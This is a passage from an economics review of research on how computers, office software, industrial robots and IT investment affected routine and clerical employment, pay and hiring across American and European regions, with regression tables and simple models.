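
The loss of routine jobs is much better established than the change in total employment. For each extra point of routine share, the proportion of working-age people in production, clerical and retail sales jobs fell by 0.36 points more per decade. At that rate, the proportion fell by about 1.3 points more per decade in an area at the 75th percentile of routine share than in one at the 25th.

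Both versions of the study put this loss at 1.8 points, which seems to be a mistake. In the text of the working paper, Autor and colleagues give the coefficient for the routine share as −0.48, which would imply a loss of about 1.8 points. In their table, however, the coefficient for the routine share is −0.36, and −0.48 is the estimate for Chinese imports. They corrected the coefficient in the article but kept the 1.8.

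The estimates for everyone together only partly support the economists' argument that growth in abstract and manual jobs largely made up for the lost routine jobs. For each extra point of routine share, abstract jobs (managerial, professional and technical) rose by 0.15 points and manual jobs (here services, craft, repair and farm work) rose by 0.01. Together these gains replace less than half of the 0.36 points of routine jobs lost. The abstract estimate has a standard error of 0.12, so the data are also compatible with full replacement or with none.

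The estimates in the table above suggest that some groups found other kinds of work, but they do not support the article's conclusion that the losses were largely offset for most demographic groups, with women as an exception. Because abstract jobs grew, the estimated gains more than replaced the routine jobs lost by men and replaced about three-quarters of those lost by people under 40. For women and for people aged 40 to 64, the combined gains in abstract and manual jobs were close to zero. For people with and without college, they replaced only about a tenth of the loss.

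The figures for women may look inconsistent with Autor and Dorn's finding that service jobs grew as a share of non-college women's employment. This is probably partly because when women in other jobs stop working, service workers become a larger share of those still employed. The two studies also cover different years and group occupations differently.

Chinese imports reduced employment in all three kinds of job, by an estimated 0.48 points per \$1,000 in routine jobs, 0.22 in manual jobs and 0.14 in abstract jobs, although the last figure is not statistically significant. Within manufacturing, the 2015 article finds that production workers accounted for only about half of the jobs lost, and managers, professionals and clerks for most of the rest. When a furniture factory loses its customers, it needs fewer managers and bookkeepers as well as fewer machine operators. A factory that buys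 accounting software may need fewer bookkeepers, but it still needs people to design and sell furniture. It is therefore plausible that computers harm total employment less than imports do, but the estimates are too imprecise to confirm this.

### From factory production to office work

The effect of computers on manufacturing jobs seems surprisingly small after 1990, given how much factories spent on computer-controlled equipment. Autor and colleagues suspected that most of the effect had come earlier, so they added the 1980s to their analysis. They also measured routine work separately for manufacturing and for the rest of the economy. The two measures are only weakly related, with a correlation of 0.18 in 1990, because many areas with large offices have few factories, and vice versa.

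The table below shows the change per decade in the share of working-age people in each kind of job associated with one extra point of routine share in the same sector. The figures come from the 2015 article, and italics again mark those whose plausible range includes zero.

| Kind of job | 1980–1990 | 1990–2000 | 2000–2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production jobs in manufacturing | −0.094 | −0.068 | *0.017* |
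| Clerical and sales jobs in manufacturing | −0.036 | −0.027 | −0.038 |
| Routine jobs outside manufacturing | −0.077 | −0.183 | −0.282 |
| Abstract jobs outside manufacturing | 0.258 | *0.065* | *0.100* |
| Manual jobs outside manufacturing | 0.068 | 0.108 | *0.057* |

In the 1980s, areas with more routine factory work lost production jobs faster than other areas. The relationship weakened in the 1990s and had disappeared by the 2000s. Outside manufacturing, the loss of routine jobs more than tripled from the 1980s to the 2000s, a large change compared with the standard errors of 0.021 and 0.057 for those decades. Within manufacturing, the loss of clerical and sales jobs continued at about the same pace. The economists conclude that computers first automated factory production and later automated information processing in offices.

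The figures also suggest that new jobs may not have kept replacing the old ones. Outside manufacturing, adding the three coefficients gives a net gain of 0.25 points in the 1980s, almost no change in the 1990s and a loss of 0.13 points in the 2000s. The last figure is very uncertain because the estimates for abstract and manual jobs in that period are imprecise. In the 1980s, a large gain in abstract jobs more than made up for the lost routine jobs, but a similar gain does not clearly appear in either later period.

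These regressions control only for the manufacturing share and the census division, plus Chinese imports after 1990. They do not control for education, so some of the growth in abstract jobs during the 1980s may reflect cities that already had many graduates. The controls seem to matter for routine jobs too. When the economists combined 1990–2007 and used their full set of controls, the coefficient for routine jobs outside manufacturing was −0.131, smaller in size than in either decade in the table. The direction of the shift from factories to offices is therefore more reliable than the size of each estimate.

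### Industrial robots and IT capital

Robots are a useful comparison because they take over physical work directly. In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) studied industrial robots, reprogrammable machines that can weld, paint or assemble without a human operator. Between 1993 and 2007, the United States added about one robot for every thousand workers.

No figures exist for how many robots each commuting zone had, so the economists built a shift-share measure that combined each zone's mix of industries with the spread of robots through the same industries in five European countries. They chose European data because robot use had spread further there, and because a problem specific to one American industry should not affect how many robots European firms bought. They then used the measure as an instrument for American robot adoption.

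They found that one more robot per thousand workers reduced a zone's private employment rate by 0.39 percentage points relative to other zones (standard error 0.09) and hourly pay by about 0.77 per cent. The fall in employment equals about six jobs per robot, including jobs lost in local shops, construction and personal services when factory workers had less to spend. As with Chinese imports, about three-quarters of the people who no longer had jobs were outside the labour force. Estimating the effect on the whole country requires a separate calculation.

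Robot exposure had no relationship with employment between 1970 and 1990, before most of the robots arrived (coefficient 0.006, standard error 0.070). This result is clearer than that of the corresponding test for the routine share, which predicted changes in the mix of jobs before computers were cheap. The main weakness is that the car industry used 38 per cent of all robots and had a Rotemberg weight of between 50 and 90 per cent in the main regressions, so a separate problem in car-making towns could affect the estimate. When the economists separated robots in the car industry from all others, the estimated losses were similar, at 0.46 and 0.37 points with full controls.

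Acemoglu and Restrepo also tested whether investment in IT had the same effect. They put a shift-share measure of IT capital in the same regression as robots. Over 1990–2007 as a whole, the coefficients were:

| Exposure | Employment rate | Hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | −0.445 (0.058) | −0.854 (0.135) |
| IT capital | 0.006 (0.009) | 0.067 (0.017) |

Standard errors are in brackets. The robot figure for employment differs from 0.39 because this regression uses the European measure directly rather than as an instrument. Pay grew faster where industries invested more in IT, but IT capital had no detectable relationship with employment. In the three other versions of the regression, its employment coefficient was also positive but never clearly different from zero. Adding IT capital hardly changed the estimate for robots.

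The sizes of the two employment coefficients can't be compared, because one is for robots per thousand workers and the other is for growth in the logarithm of IT capital. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the different signs to what the machines do. A robot that replaces a welder reduces the demand for labour unless lower costs increase output enough to compensate, whereas a computer that helps an engineer work faster raises output without first taking over anyone's job.

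This account fits some kinds of IT better than others. Payroll software replaces clerks much as a robot replaces welders, but the measure of IT capital combines such software with the computers engineers use. The regression also controls for the routine share, which may have removed some of the effect of software on clerical jobs. The result shows that robots and general IT investment had different local effects, but some kinds of software may still have reduced employment.

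The robot results also qualify the conclusion that the automation of factory production had ended by 2000. Acemoglu and Restrepo found a larger effect of robots in 2000–2007 than over the whole period, with a loss of about 0.59 points for each robot per thousand workers. Across industries, the correlation between robot adoption and the share of routine tasks was −0.01. The routine share may therefore have stopped predicting losses of production jobs because it did not identify where robots were being installed.

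Migration also means that the employment rate leaves out part of the loss. In the version of the regression that uses two shorter periods, one more robot per thousand workers reduced the number of people in work by about 2 per cent. A lower employment rate accounted for 1.5 points of that decline and a smaller population for 0.5. The employment rate alone would therefore miss a quarter of the estimated decline in jobs, although the population estimates are imprecise.

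### Evidence on timing from European regions

European studies have separated ICT into more detailed categories than American studies have. Jestl (2022), in *Industrial Robots, and Information and Communication Technology*, used regional data from most EU countries and the United Kingdom for 2001 to 2016 and found fairly weak effects on total employment. Computer equipment was associated with job growth in manufacturing but not elsewhere, and communication equipment had no effect on employment. Software and databases reduced employment inside and outside manufacturing, and were the only technology that affected total employment. This supports the suspicion that a single measure of IT capital can hide job losses from software.

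Long periods can also hide job losses. In *Automation and Employment over the Technology Life Cycle* (2024), Jaccoud, Petit and colleagues examined 163 regions in 12 European countries from 1995 to 2017. They divided these years into phases when investment in a technology sped up, as firms adopted something new, and phases when it slowed. For example, investment in computer equipment sped up from 2004 to 2008, as cloud computing and easier-to-use devices spread, and slowed from 2008 to 2014.

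Over the whole period, ICT had a negligible effect on the employment rate, but there were gains and losses within the shorter phases. In the cycle that began around 2004, the losses came mainly in the later phase. The paper's conclusion describes both phases as negative, but this seems to be a slip, because its results section reports gains in the first. Jaccoud and colleagues suggest that firms keep their workers while they learn to use a new technology, then replace some of them once it has become standard. Growth in sales and new kinds of work may later make up for the losses.

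If American areas went through similar cycles, comparisons over ten years would miss much of the disruption. But the European timing may instead reflect the wider economy, which mostly boomed from 2004 to 2008 and then went through the financial crisis and the euro crisis from 2008 to 2014. Jaccoud and colleagues control for domestic demand and for trade with China, but the crises may have affected regions with different industries differently in ways these controls don't capture.

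The estimates are also large enough to warrant caution. The paper estimates that the employment rate fell by an average of 1 to 2 percentage points a year during the various phases of ICT investment. A loss of that size in each of the six years from 2008 to 2014 would total 6 to 12 points, which seems too large for ICT alone. The study makes a good case for looking at shorter periods, but its estimates probably include some effects of the recession.

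## Office software and the loss of clerical jobs

Acemoglu and Restrepo's broad measure of IT capital could have hidden a loss of clerical jobs. Clerical work is large enough to study separately. Secretaries, bookkeepers, receptionists, stock clerks and other office support workers made up about 13 per cent of American employment between 2007 and 2016, a larger share than manufacturing.

Office software can change clerical jobs as well as eliminate them. Dillender and Forsythe give the example of mail merge, which lets one clerk send personalised letters to thousands of customers. The employer can then cut a job or use the hours saved to give the clerk other work, such as preparing accounts. The choice depends partly on clerks' wages. Employers in San Francisco have to pay clerks enough to cover local rents, but the software costs the same everywhere.

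### Adverts for the same job

Dillender and Forsythe's adverts come from Burning Glass Technologies, a company that gathered vacancies from about 40,000 job boards and company websites. They searched the adverts for 821 product names and general terms, such as QuickBooks or "spreadsheet software", and counted how many technologies each advert listed. They then estimated:

$$y_i = \beta\,\text{Software}_i + \delta\,\text{Length}_i + \text{fixed effects} + \varepsilon_i$$

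Here $y_i$ is something the employer asks for in advert $i$, such as a degree, and $\text{Length}_i$ is the number of other skills in the advert. The fixed effects determine which adverts the regression compares. The broadest version covers 15.5 million adverts and controls only for the month and the commuting zone. The narrowest compares adverts from the same employer, in the same area, with the same job title. For example, it measures how Facebook's requirements for an executive assistant in Seattle changed when the list of software changed. About 5.3 million adverts are for a job that appears more than once.

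The table shows what one more technology in an advert goes with. The figures in brackets are averages for each sample.

| What the employer asks for | All adverts | Same employer, area and job title |
|---|---|---|
| Any education requirement | +1.6 points (52%) | +2.8 points (61%) |
| A college degree, among adverts that mention education | +3.6 points (24%) | +0.2 points (17%) |
| Years of experience | +0.21 (1.00) | +0.12 (0.95) |
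| Accounting and finance tasks | +31% | +9% |
| Research tasks | +14% | +4% |
| Basic administrative tasks, such as typing | +16% | +6% |
| Sales and customer service tasks | −23% | −7% |

The figures for college degrees differ most between the two columns. Employers that list more software are more likely to want a graduate, but almost entirely because they are hiring for different jobs. For example, a company may want both a degree and PowerPoint from an executive assistant but neither from a mail clerk. When the same job gained a technology, the demand for a degree hardly changed, while much more of the rise in required experience remained.

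The narrow comparison could miss some of the change, because an employer that adopts new software may also replace the job title "typist" with "office coordinator". Comparing all office support adverts from the same employer in the same area avoids this problem, but the increase for college degrees is still only 0.6 points.

Employers also added new tasks without removing the old ones. Job adverts that mentioned more software listed more accounting, research and writing, but also more typing and filing. The adverts may exaggerate how much routine work remained, because they do not show how long each task takes. Online adverts have no space limit, so an employer can keep listing typing even if it now takes only an hour a week.

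The 2019 version's results are less reliable because Dillender and Forsythe did not control for the length of the advert. Longer adverts mention more of everything, including software. In the 2019 figures, one more technology raised the chance of an education requirement by 5.8 points in the full sample, over three times the later estimate. Some results changed direction between versions. Within the same job, tasks typical of mostly female occupations with few graduates, such as food preparation and retail sales, rose by 10 per cent in the 2019 version and fell by 11 per cent in the 2022 version.

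To see when education requirements changed, Dillender and Forsythe studied 1.1 million job adverts from employers that had hired office staff in 2007 and 2010 without mentioning software. Requirements had already started to rise before the year these employers first listed software, then rose sharply that year and stayed higher afterwards. Some employers were probably becoming more demanding anyway, perhaps because more graduates were applying. A better-educated workforce would also have made new software easier to introduce.

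### Predicting local software use

Job adverts do not show employment or pay, so Dillender and Forsythe used census data for 741 commuting zones in 2007 and 2010–2016. They related each outcome to their index of local software use, controlling for permanent differences between zones and changes common to all zones.

Local software use may depend on local conditions, such as a shortage of graduates or a business slump. They therefore predicted it from national adverts:

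$$\text{Predicted software}_{gt} = \sum_o \hat{s}_{og} \times T_{o,-g,t}$$

$T_{o,-g,t}$ is the average number of technologies in adverts for clerical occupation $o$ in year $t$, leaving out zone $g$. $\hat{s}_{og}$ is the expected share of zone $g$'s workers in that occupation, given the zone's industries in 2000. A second version uses industries from 1970.

The prediction works because software spread unevenly among clerical jobs. Between 2007 and 2016, the average number of technologies listed in an advert rose from 0.89 to 1.68 for secretaries and from 0.69 to 1.65 for bookkeeping clerks, but only from 0.21 to 0.23 for stock clerks. Suppose that, based on its industries, zone A is expected to have 10 per cent of its workers employed as secretaries and 2 per cent as stock clerks, while the expected shares in zone B are 4 and 8 per cent. Predicted software then rises by 0.079 in zone A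 and 0.033 in zone B.

Zone A's prediction also rises faster if it has more clerks of every kind. This is a problem because clerical work was shrinking across the country. If every zone lost a tenth of its clerical jobs for reasons unrelated to software, a zone with 16 per cent of its workers in such jobs would lose 1.6 points and a zone with 12 per cent would lose 1.2 points. The difference would then appear in the regression as an effect of software.

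### Fewer clerks and higher pay for some

The table shows the effect of a one standard deviation increase in software use, based on the variation across zones in 2007. For scale, the average zone over the whole period was about one standard deviation above the 2007 average. The estimates use industries from 2000. They are the same in both versions of the study, but the standard errors differ.

| Outcome | Estimate | Standard error, 2022 | Standard error, 2019 |
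|---|---|---|---|
| Office support, share of all jobs (points) | −1.06 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Office support, share of working-age people (points) | −0.58 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Employment rate (points) | 1.02 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Pay in office support, graduates (%) | 3.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Pay in office support, others (%) | −1.8 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Pay in other jobs, graduates (%) | −2.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Pay in other jobs, others (%) | −4.3 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
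| Total pay per working-age person (%) | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Office support's share of employment fell by about 1 percentage point, or roughly 7 to 8 per cent of its average level. The share of office support workers with a degree rose by 2.8 percentage points, from an average of 15 per cent. These results are consistent with employers needing fewer clerks and expecting more from those they keep. They also support Autor and Dorn's suggestion that clerical pay rose in routine-intensive areas because the least skilled clerical jobs disappeared.

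The pay rise for graduates in office support is less certain than the loss of jobs. In 2019, Dillender and Forsythe allowed errors to be correlated among zones in the same state, which gave a plausible range from a loss of about 0.6 per cent to a gain of 7.5 per cent. The 2022 version of their paper drops this allowance, which moves the bottom of the range just above zero. The 2019 standard errors seem safer, since neighbouring zones often share the same booms and slumps.

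The size of the loss of clerical jobs is also uncertain. The coefficient for office support's share of employment is −1.06 with the instrument and −0.07 without it. Random error in the index may have pulled the estimate without the instrument toward zero, but to explain the whole gap, that error would have to account for about 93 per cent of the index's variation after the controls. The instrument probably also picks up something else, such as the general decline in zones with many clerks.

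Dillender and Forsythe also compared changes over longer periods, from 2007 to 2012 and from 2012 to 2016. They describe the results as similar but less precise, which understates the change for clerical employment. The estimated loss falls from 0.58 to 0.10 points of the working-age population, while the standard error barely changes, from 0.14 to 0.16. The smaller estimate is not statistically significant, nor is the 0.17-point loss estimated with 1970 industries.

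The loss of clerical jobs does not depend on big cities, which supports the original result. Without the 44 zones that had more than a million people in 2007, the estimate rises to 1.06 points of the working-age population and is still significant. Overall, the evidence makes some loss of clerical jobs likely, but the figure of 1 percentage point of employment could easily be too high.

### Total employment and other workers' pay

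Total employment rose in areas where software use rose. In an area with 100,000 working-age people, the estimates imply about 600 fewer people in office support and 1,600 more in other jobs, a net gain of about 1,000. Nearly all of the gain went to women with a college degree, whose employment rate rose by 2.3 percentage points. The estimates for men and for women without a degree are close to zero.

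About 85 per cent of office support workers had no degree, so the women who gained jobs were mostly not the clerks who lost them. Business and computer occupations grew most. Dillender and Forsythe suggest that more productive offices raised local demand for labour, and that offices needed workers to maintain the new software.

Other workers' pay fell, by about 4 per cent for those without a degree and by 1 to 2 per cent for graduates, depending on whether the instrument uses industries from 1970 or 2000. The largest fall, about 6 per cent, was in mostly female occupations with few graduates, such as food preparation, personal care and health support. If women who would once have become clerks applied for these jobs instead, the extra competition would lower pay there. But the figures are for annual pay, so they may also have fallen because people worked fewer hours or weeks. For example,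 a new part-time restaurant worker lowers the average even if hourly rates stay the same.

In the 2019 version of their paper, Dillender and Forsythe reported that local employment and total pay per working-age person both increased. In the 2022 version, they claimed only the increase in employment in the abstract, and in the introduction they described the change in pay per person as indistinguishable from zero. The estimates did not change. With 2000 industries, the increase in pay per person is 1.2 per cent in both versions, with a plausible range that includes zero, so the later wording is more accurate.

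Dillender and Forsythe also used pay to judge how office software affects clerks' work. In a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, a tool that makes clerks better at all their tasks raises their pay relative to everyone else's, while a tool that takes over their tasks lowers it. Office support pay rose by 5.5 per cent relative to the pay of non-graduates in other jobs and by 3.5 per cent relative to that of graduates. They conclude that the software did more to make clerks productive than to take over their tasks. However, much of the relative gain came from falling pay elsewhere, and some from the rising share of graduates in office support. Among workers without a degree, clerks' pay rose by 2.5 per cent relative to pay in other jobs.

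Both the rise in total employment and the relative pay gains depend on the largest cities. Without the 44 zones of more than a million people, the increase in the employment rate falls from 1.02 to 0.43 points, with a standard error of 0.49, and neither relative pay gain is significant. In the 2019 version, Dillender and Forsythe dropped what they describe as the largest 10 per cent of zones, with an even less favourable result: the instrument no longer predicted local software use.

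Dillender and Forsythe acknowledge that large cities with many law firms and accountants were growing for other reasons. They therefore looked for an industry whose 1970 employment share was unrelated to later population growth, and chose bus services and urban transit. Using that share as an instrument, they again found fewer clerks and a higher employment rate. This check is only weakly reassuring, because cities with large bus networks in 1970 differed from other cities in ways that may have helped them after 2007 whether or not their offices bought software.

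The recession between 2007 and 2010 is another reason to doubt that software raised employment. Areas dominated by professional services probably recovered differently from areas that depended on construction or car manufacturing. Software would then appear to raise employment in places where the recession had simply done less lasting damage.

### Hiring after the 2008 recession

The recession may also have changed how quickly employers adopted software. Hershbein and Kahn (2018), in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, found that employers in the metropolitan areas hit hardest by the recession raised their skill requirements and IT investment more than employers elsewhere. Reorganising an office disrupts work, so a firm loses less business by doing it when sales are already low.

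In the working-paper version, Hershbein and Kahn used nearly 100 million Burning Glass job adverts from 381 metropolitan areas, covering 2007 and 2010–2015. They measured the recession's severity in each area by predicting its employment slowdown from its mix of industries and the national decline in each industry. They compared the change in adverts since 2007 in an area at the 90th percentile of severity with the change in an area at the 10th.

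Adverts in the harder-hit area became about 5 percentage points more likely to ask for education and about 5 points more likely to ask for experience. They became 2 to 3 points more likely to ask for computer skills or cognitive skills such as research and problem solving. These differences are in addition to a national rise in the share of adverts with an education requirement, from 34 per cent in 2007 to 57 per cent in 2010–2015. Some of that rise may reflect changes in which employers advertise online.

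Higher requirements alone would not show that jobs had changed, because employers can be choosy when many people are looking for work. But most of the difference in requirements between areas remained in 2015, after their unemployment rates had converged, and the employers that raised requirements early in the recovery accounted for much of this persistence. According to the Harte-Hanks surveys, harder-hit areas also bought relatively more personal computers after the recession, which a temporary surplus of applicants does not easily explain. The firms that bought more computers were more likely to raise requirements.

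The main gap in Hershbein and Kahn's evidence is that they had job adverts for only one year before the recession, so they could not tell whether requirements were already rising faster in the areas that later suffered most. However, they found that employment rates for people with and without some college education moved similarly in these areas and elsewhere before 2007.

Their results for clerical employment differ from Dillender and Forsythe's. In harder-hit areas, routine manual jobs, such as machine operation, declined persistently. Routine cognitive jobs, which include clerical, administrative and sales work, had the largest increase in skill requirements but no relative loss of employment, and their pay and employment grew modestly faster after the recession. Employers in these areas therefore bought more computers without reducing clerical employment relative to other areas.

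The results may differ partly because Hershbein and Kahn include sales workers. Hershbein and Kahn also compare areas by the severity of the recession, while Dillender and Forsythe compare them by the software their industries were likely to adopt. Still, the conflicting results make it harder to claim that more office technology always means fewer local clerical jobs. The two studies agree more on how the jobs themselves changed.

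### Why expensive cities replace more clerks

Dillender and Forsythe reason that local conditions should not affect the cost of software, because it has a single national price. But local conditions do affect the cost of employing a clerk, and Eeckhout and colleagues centre their explanation on this.

Suppose a software package costs \$25,000 a year and does half of a clerk's work. A clerk costs \$40,000 a year in a cheap city and \$60,000 in an expensive one. The software would save \$20,000 in wages in the cheap city and \$30,000 in the expensive one, so only firms in the expensive city buy it. If the price falls to \$15,000, firms in both cities buy it. Some tasks are harder to automate than others, so at any given price, some are worth automating only where pay is high.

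The American Economic Association's *IT investment and the earnings distribution* (2026) describes two main facts from the study, which was published in January 2026. Firms in expensive cities invest more in IT per worker, and routine cognitive jobs, such as those of bookkeepers, administrative assistants and data-entry clerks, declined substantially faster there. Cities with higher rents tended to have a larger share of their workers in such jobs in 1990, but a smaller share by 2015.

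In the 2021 draft, Eeckhout and colleagues found that IT spending per worker was higher where housing was expensive, even after they allowed for industry and the size of each site, and when they compared sites belonging to the same company. The mix of companies in each place therefore does not fully explain the difference in IT investment. Rents from 1980 also helped to predict IT budgets in 2015, so the link is not due only to recent technology booms pushing up rents.

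Even within one company, higher budgets in expensive cities may partly reflect the higher pay of IT staff there. The draft's results for enterprise resource planning software avoid this problem and point in the same direction, but they are weaker.

### A model of cities, rents and IT

A city with a successful industry will have high pay, high rents, many engineers and a lot of IT, so a link between rents and IT cannot show that one causes the other. Eeckhout and colleagues built a model of how these are determined together.

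Workers in the model differ in their abilities and in the cities they like. Each chooses an occupation and a city, weighing pay against housing costs. Firms in each city choose how many workers of each kind to employ and how much IT to buy. Cities differ in their firms' productivity, in how pleasant they are to live in and in how easily they can add housing. Firms can buy any amount of IT at the same price in every city.

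When a city becomes more productive, its firms offer higher pay and people move in. Rents rise, so firms have to pay clerks more, while the price of IT stays the same. Firms then use more IT and fewer clerks. Engineers and managers, whose work IT helps with, become more concentrated in the expensive city, while clerical work shifts towards cheaper ones. Part of the relative decline of clerical jobs in expensive cities therefore reflects jobs changing location, and need not mean an equal loss of jobs nationally.

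The strength of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution between workers and IT. If the elasticity $\sigma$ is constant, the amount of IT per worker is:

$$\frac{K}{L} = A\left(\frac{w}{p}\right)^{\sigma}$$

$K$ is the amount of IT, $L$ the number of workers in an occupation, $w$ their pay and $p$ the price of IT. $A$ is a constant that reflects how useful IT is in that occupation. The published estimates of $\sigma$ are 2.5 for routine cognitive work and 0.87 for nonroutine cognitive work, such as science and engineering. Autor and Dorn assumed that the figure for routine work was above 1.

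Suppose every occupation pays 20 per cent more in one city than in another. With an elasticity of 2.5 for bookkeepers, firms in the higher-paying city use $1.2^{2.5} = 1.58$ times as much IT per bookkeeper as firms in the other city. With an elasticity of 0.87 for engineers, they use only $1.2^{0.87} = 1.17$ times as much per engineer.

The next table shows what happens in an invented firm when the price of IT falls by 65 per cent and pay stays the same.

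| | Bookkeeper (elasticity 2.5) | Engineer (elasticity 0.87) |
|---|---|---|
| Annual pay | \$50,000 | \$100,000 |
| IT spending per worker before | \$2,000 | \$10,000 |
| IT spending per worker after | \$9,700 | \$8,700 |
| Amount of IT per worker | 13.8 times as much | 2.5 times as much |
| Workers needed for the same output | 20% fewer | 8% fewer |

The firm could do its existing work with fewer bookkeepers and fewer engineers. Whether it cuts jobs depends on how much more of each kind of work it wants once the work is cheaper. In this example, the costs of bookkeeping and engineering each fall by about 9 per cent. The firm would need about 8 per cent more engineering to keep all its engineers busy, which is easy to imagine, but 26 per cent more bookkeeping to keep all its bookkeepers busy. Few firms would want that much more bookkeeping for such a small saving.

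### What cheaper IT explains

Eeckhout and colleagues then used the model to estimate how the labour market would have looked if IT had stayed at its 1990 price instead of falling by 65 per cent by 2015. According to the American Economic Association, the fall in prices explains about 30 per cent of the difference between expensive and cheap cities in the decline of routine cognitive employment. For example, if the share of these jobs had fallen by 6 points in expensive cities and 4 points in cheap ones, cheaper IT would account for 0.6 points of the 2-point difference.

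The 2021 draft gives a similar figure, 28 per cent, but it refers to the overall shift from routine to nonroutine cognitive jobs, not the difference between cities. The draft also attributes half of the widening pay gap between the two kinds of work to cheaper IT. The published model predicts that nonroutine workers earn a larger premium over routine workers in expensive cities, which matches the data for 1990 to 2015.

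The two facts about IT spending and clerical jobs come directly from the data. The elasticities, the 30 per cent figure and the conclusion that housing costs drive the adoption of IT all depend on the model. The elasticities also draw on earlier evidence from national trends, so they do not rest on comparisons between cities alone. If clerks were harder to replace than an elasticity of 2.5 implies, cheaper IT would probably explain less of the difference.

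The price of IT is another uncertain input. A fall of 65 per cent over 25 years is about 4 per cent a year, much slower than the fall in Nordhaus's figures for raw computing. A slower fall is reasonable for a firm's total IT costs, which include software and support, but it leaves out much of the improvement in what an office could do with a computer. A larger effective fall would give cheaper IT a larger role unless the elasticities also changed.

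The fall in IT prices does not explain the other 70 per cent in the model, and no separate estimates divide it among causes. Some of it may come from growth in other jobs. When a city adds software engineers and consultants, clerks become a smaller share of its workers even if none of them loses a job. This would happen under Cerina and colleagues' account, in which technology raised the productivity of skilled workers most in large cities. The supply of graduates may also matter, because the economists Paul Beaudry, Mark Doms and Ethan Lewis found that personal computers arrived first in cities where skilled workers were plentiful. Eeckhout and colleagues control for this supply when they relate IT spending to rents, but it could still have affected clerical jobs in other ways.

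Rents could also have driven clerical work out of expensive cities even if computers had not become cheaper. If a city restricts building while its economy grows, rents rise and firms have a reason to move their billing departments somewhere cheaper. Better communications make such a move easier, since a bank's head office in Manhattan can send records to clerks in Florida in seconds. The jobs then leave because of ICT, even though software has not replaced the clerks. It would therefore be wrong to treat the 70 per cent as the share unrelated to technology.

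## Computers, internet access and local pay and hiring

Expensive cities also tend to have many graduates, which gives firms there another reason to buy computers. Beaudry, Doms and Lewis (2010), in *Should the PC be Considered a Technological Revolution*, start from this link and examine where firms adopted PCs fastest and what happened to graduates' pay there, rather than how much of a city's work a computer could do. Other economists have studied business use of the internet and broadband in the same way. They mostly find gains in pay or jobs, while researchers studying routine work find that some jobs disappeared.

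### Why firms adopt PCs where graduates are plentiful

In Beaudry and colleagues' model, firms in every city can make the same product by an old method or a new one:

$$Y_{\text{old}} = K^{1-\alpha}\left[aS^{\rho} + (1-a)U^{\rho}\right]^{\alpha/\rho}$$

$$Y_{\text{new}} = P^{1-\alpha}\left[bS^{\rho} + (1-b)U^{\rho}\right]^{\alpha/\rho}, \qquad a < b < 1$$

$S$ is the number of skilled workers, or graduates, and $U$ is the number of other workers. The old method uses ordinary capital ($K$) and the new one uses PCs ($P$). Because $b$ is larger than $a$, a firm that switches to PCs wants more graduates relative to other workers. The constant $\alpha$ is the weight of labour in production, and $\rho$, which lies between 0 and 1, determines how easily one kind of worker can replace the other.

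Before PCs arrive, graduates' pay relative to that of other workers is:

$$\frac{w_S}{w_U} = \frac{a}{1-a}\left(\frac{S}{U}\right)^{-(1-\rho)}$$

Graduates are relatively cheap to hire where they are plentiful. PCs cost the same everywhere, so when their price is moderate, the new PC-based method is worthwhile only in cities where graduates are cheap enough to hire.

The table shows an invented case with $\rho = 0.5$, $a/(1-a) = 0.8$ and $b/(1-b) = 1.12$. At the assumed price of PCs, firms begin to switch when a city has 25 graduates per 100 other workers, and all have switched by 49 per 100.

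| Graduates per 100 other workers | Graduates' extra pay before PCs | Graduates' extra pay after PCs | Method in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100% | 100% | Old only |
| 36 | 33% | 60% | Both |
| 49 | 14% | 60% | New only |

The pay gap between graduates and other workers grows most in cities where graduates were most plentiful, because they were initially cheapest there. But the gap does not end up larger there than elsewhere. If it did, firms in those cities would have had no reason to adopt PCs before firms in other cities.

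The pay gap between graduates and other workers stays at 60 per cent as long as there are between 25 and 49 graduates per 100 other workers. When more graduates arrive within this range, more firms switch to PCs and hire them at the going rate. Beaudry and colleagues define a technological revolution as a period when a larger supply of graduates speeds up PC adoption without lowering graduates' relative pay. During this period, sending more people to college would do little to reduce wage inequality.

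The basic model assumes that workers cannot move between cities. Its main predictions still hold when workers can move, as long as cities differ in how easily they can provide the housing graduates want.

### Evidence from 217 metropolitan areas

Beaudry and colleagues tested the model on 217 metropolitan areas, using the Harte-Hanks measure of PCs per employee, adjusted for industry and workplace size. In 1990 the median area had one PC for every six workers, and by 2000 it had one for every two. They measured skill as the ratio of college-educated workers to all others, splitting workers with some college but no four-year degree evenly between the two groups. They measured the pay gap between people with exactly 16 and exactly 12 years of schooling, adjusting for experience and other personal characteristics.

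Firms adopted PCs faster where graduates were plentiful. With controls for industry mix and population, an area whose skill ratio was 10 per cent higher in 1980 had about 1.1 more PCs per 100 employees in 2000. Firms adopted fewer PCs where graduates had been relatively expensive in 1980.

The pay gap then grew more in the better-educated areas (coefficient 0.106, standard error 0.027). In 1980, 16 per cent of workers in Hickory, North Carolina, counted as college-educated, against 44 per cent in Tallahassee, Florida. The estimates imply that, for two cities with this difference in education, the pay gap grew by about 14 log points more in the better-educated one over 20 years, which is similar to the whole increase in the average city.

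In the model, a technological revolution also flattens the relationship between the supply of graduates and their relative pay. The next table gives the coefficient for each period from a regression of the pay gap on the log of the skill ratio, with controls.

| Period | Coefficient | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 and 1950 combined | −0.089 | 0.038 |
| 1980 | −0.169 | 0.020 |
| 2000 | −0.033 | 0.027 |
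| 2006–2008 | 0.035 | 0.026 |

In 1980, an area with a 10 per cent higher skill ratio had a pay gap between graduates and others about 1.6 log points smaller. By 2000 this relationship had almost disappeared, as the model predicts. Areas with more PCs did not have larger pay gaps in 2000 (coefficient 0.001, standard error 0.07). Among individuals, however, the gap was about 15 log points larger for computer users than for non-users in 2001. If PCs had been spread across areas by chance and had raised graduates' pay where they were adopted, areas with more PCs should have had larger gaps.

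Educated cities may have changed after 1980 for reasons unrelated to computers. To address this, Beaudry and colleagues used the share of 15- to 19-year-olds enrolled in school in 1880, long before the PC, as an instrument for the 1980 skill ratio. With this instrument, the estimated effect on the growth of the pay gap is 0.209, with a plausible range from about 0.05 to 0.37. But good schools in 1880 could have brought a city wealth and modern industry over the following century, and the economists acknowledge that no historical instrument can rule this out.

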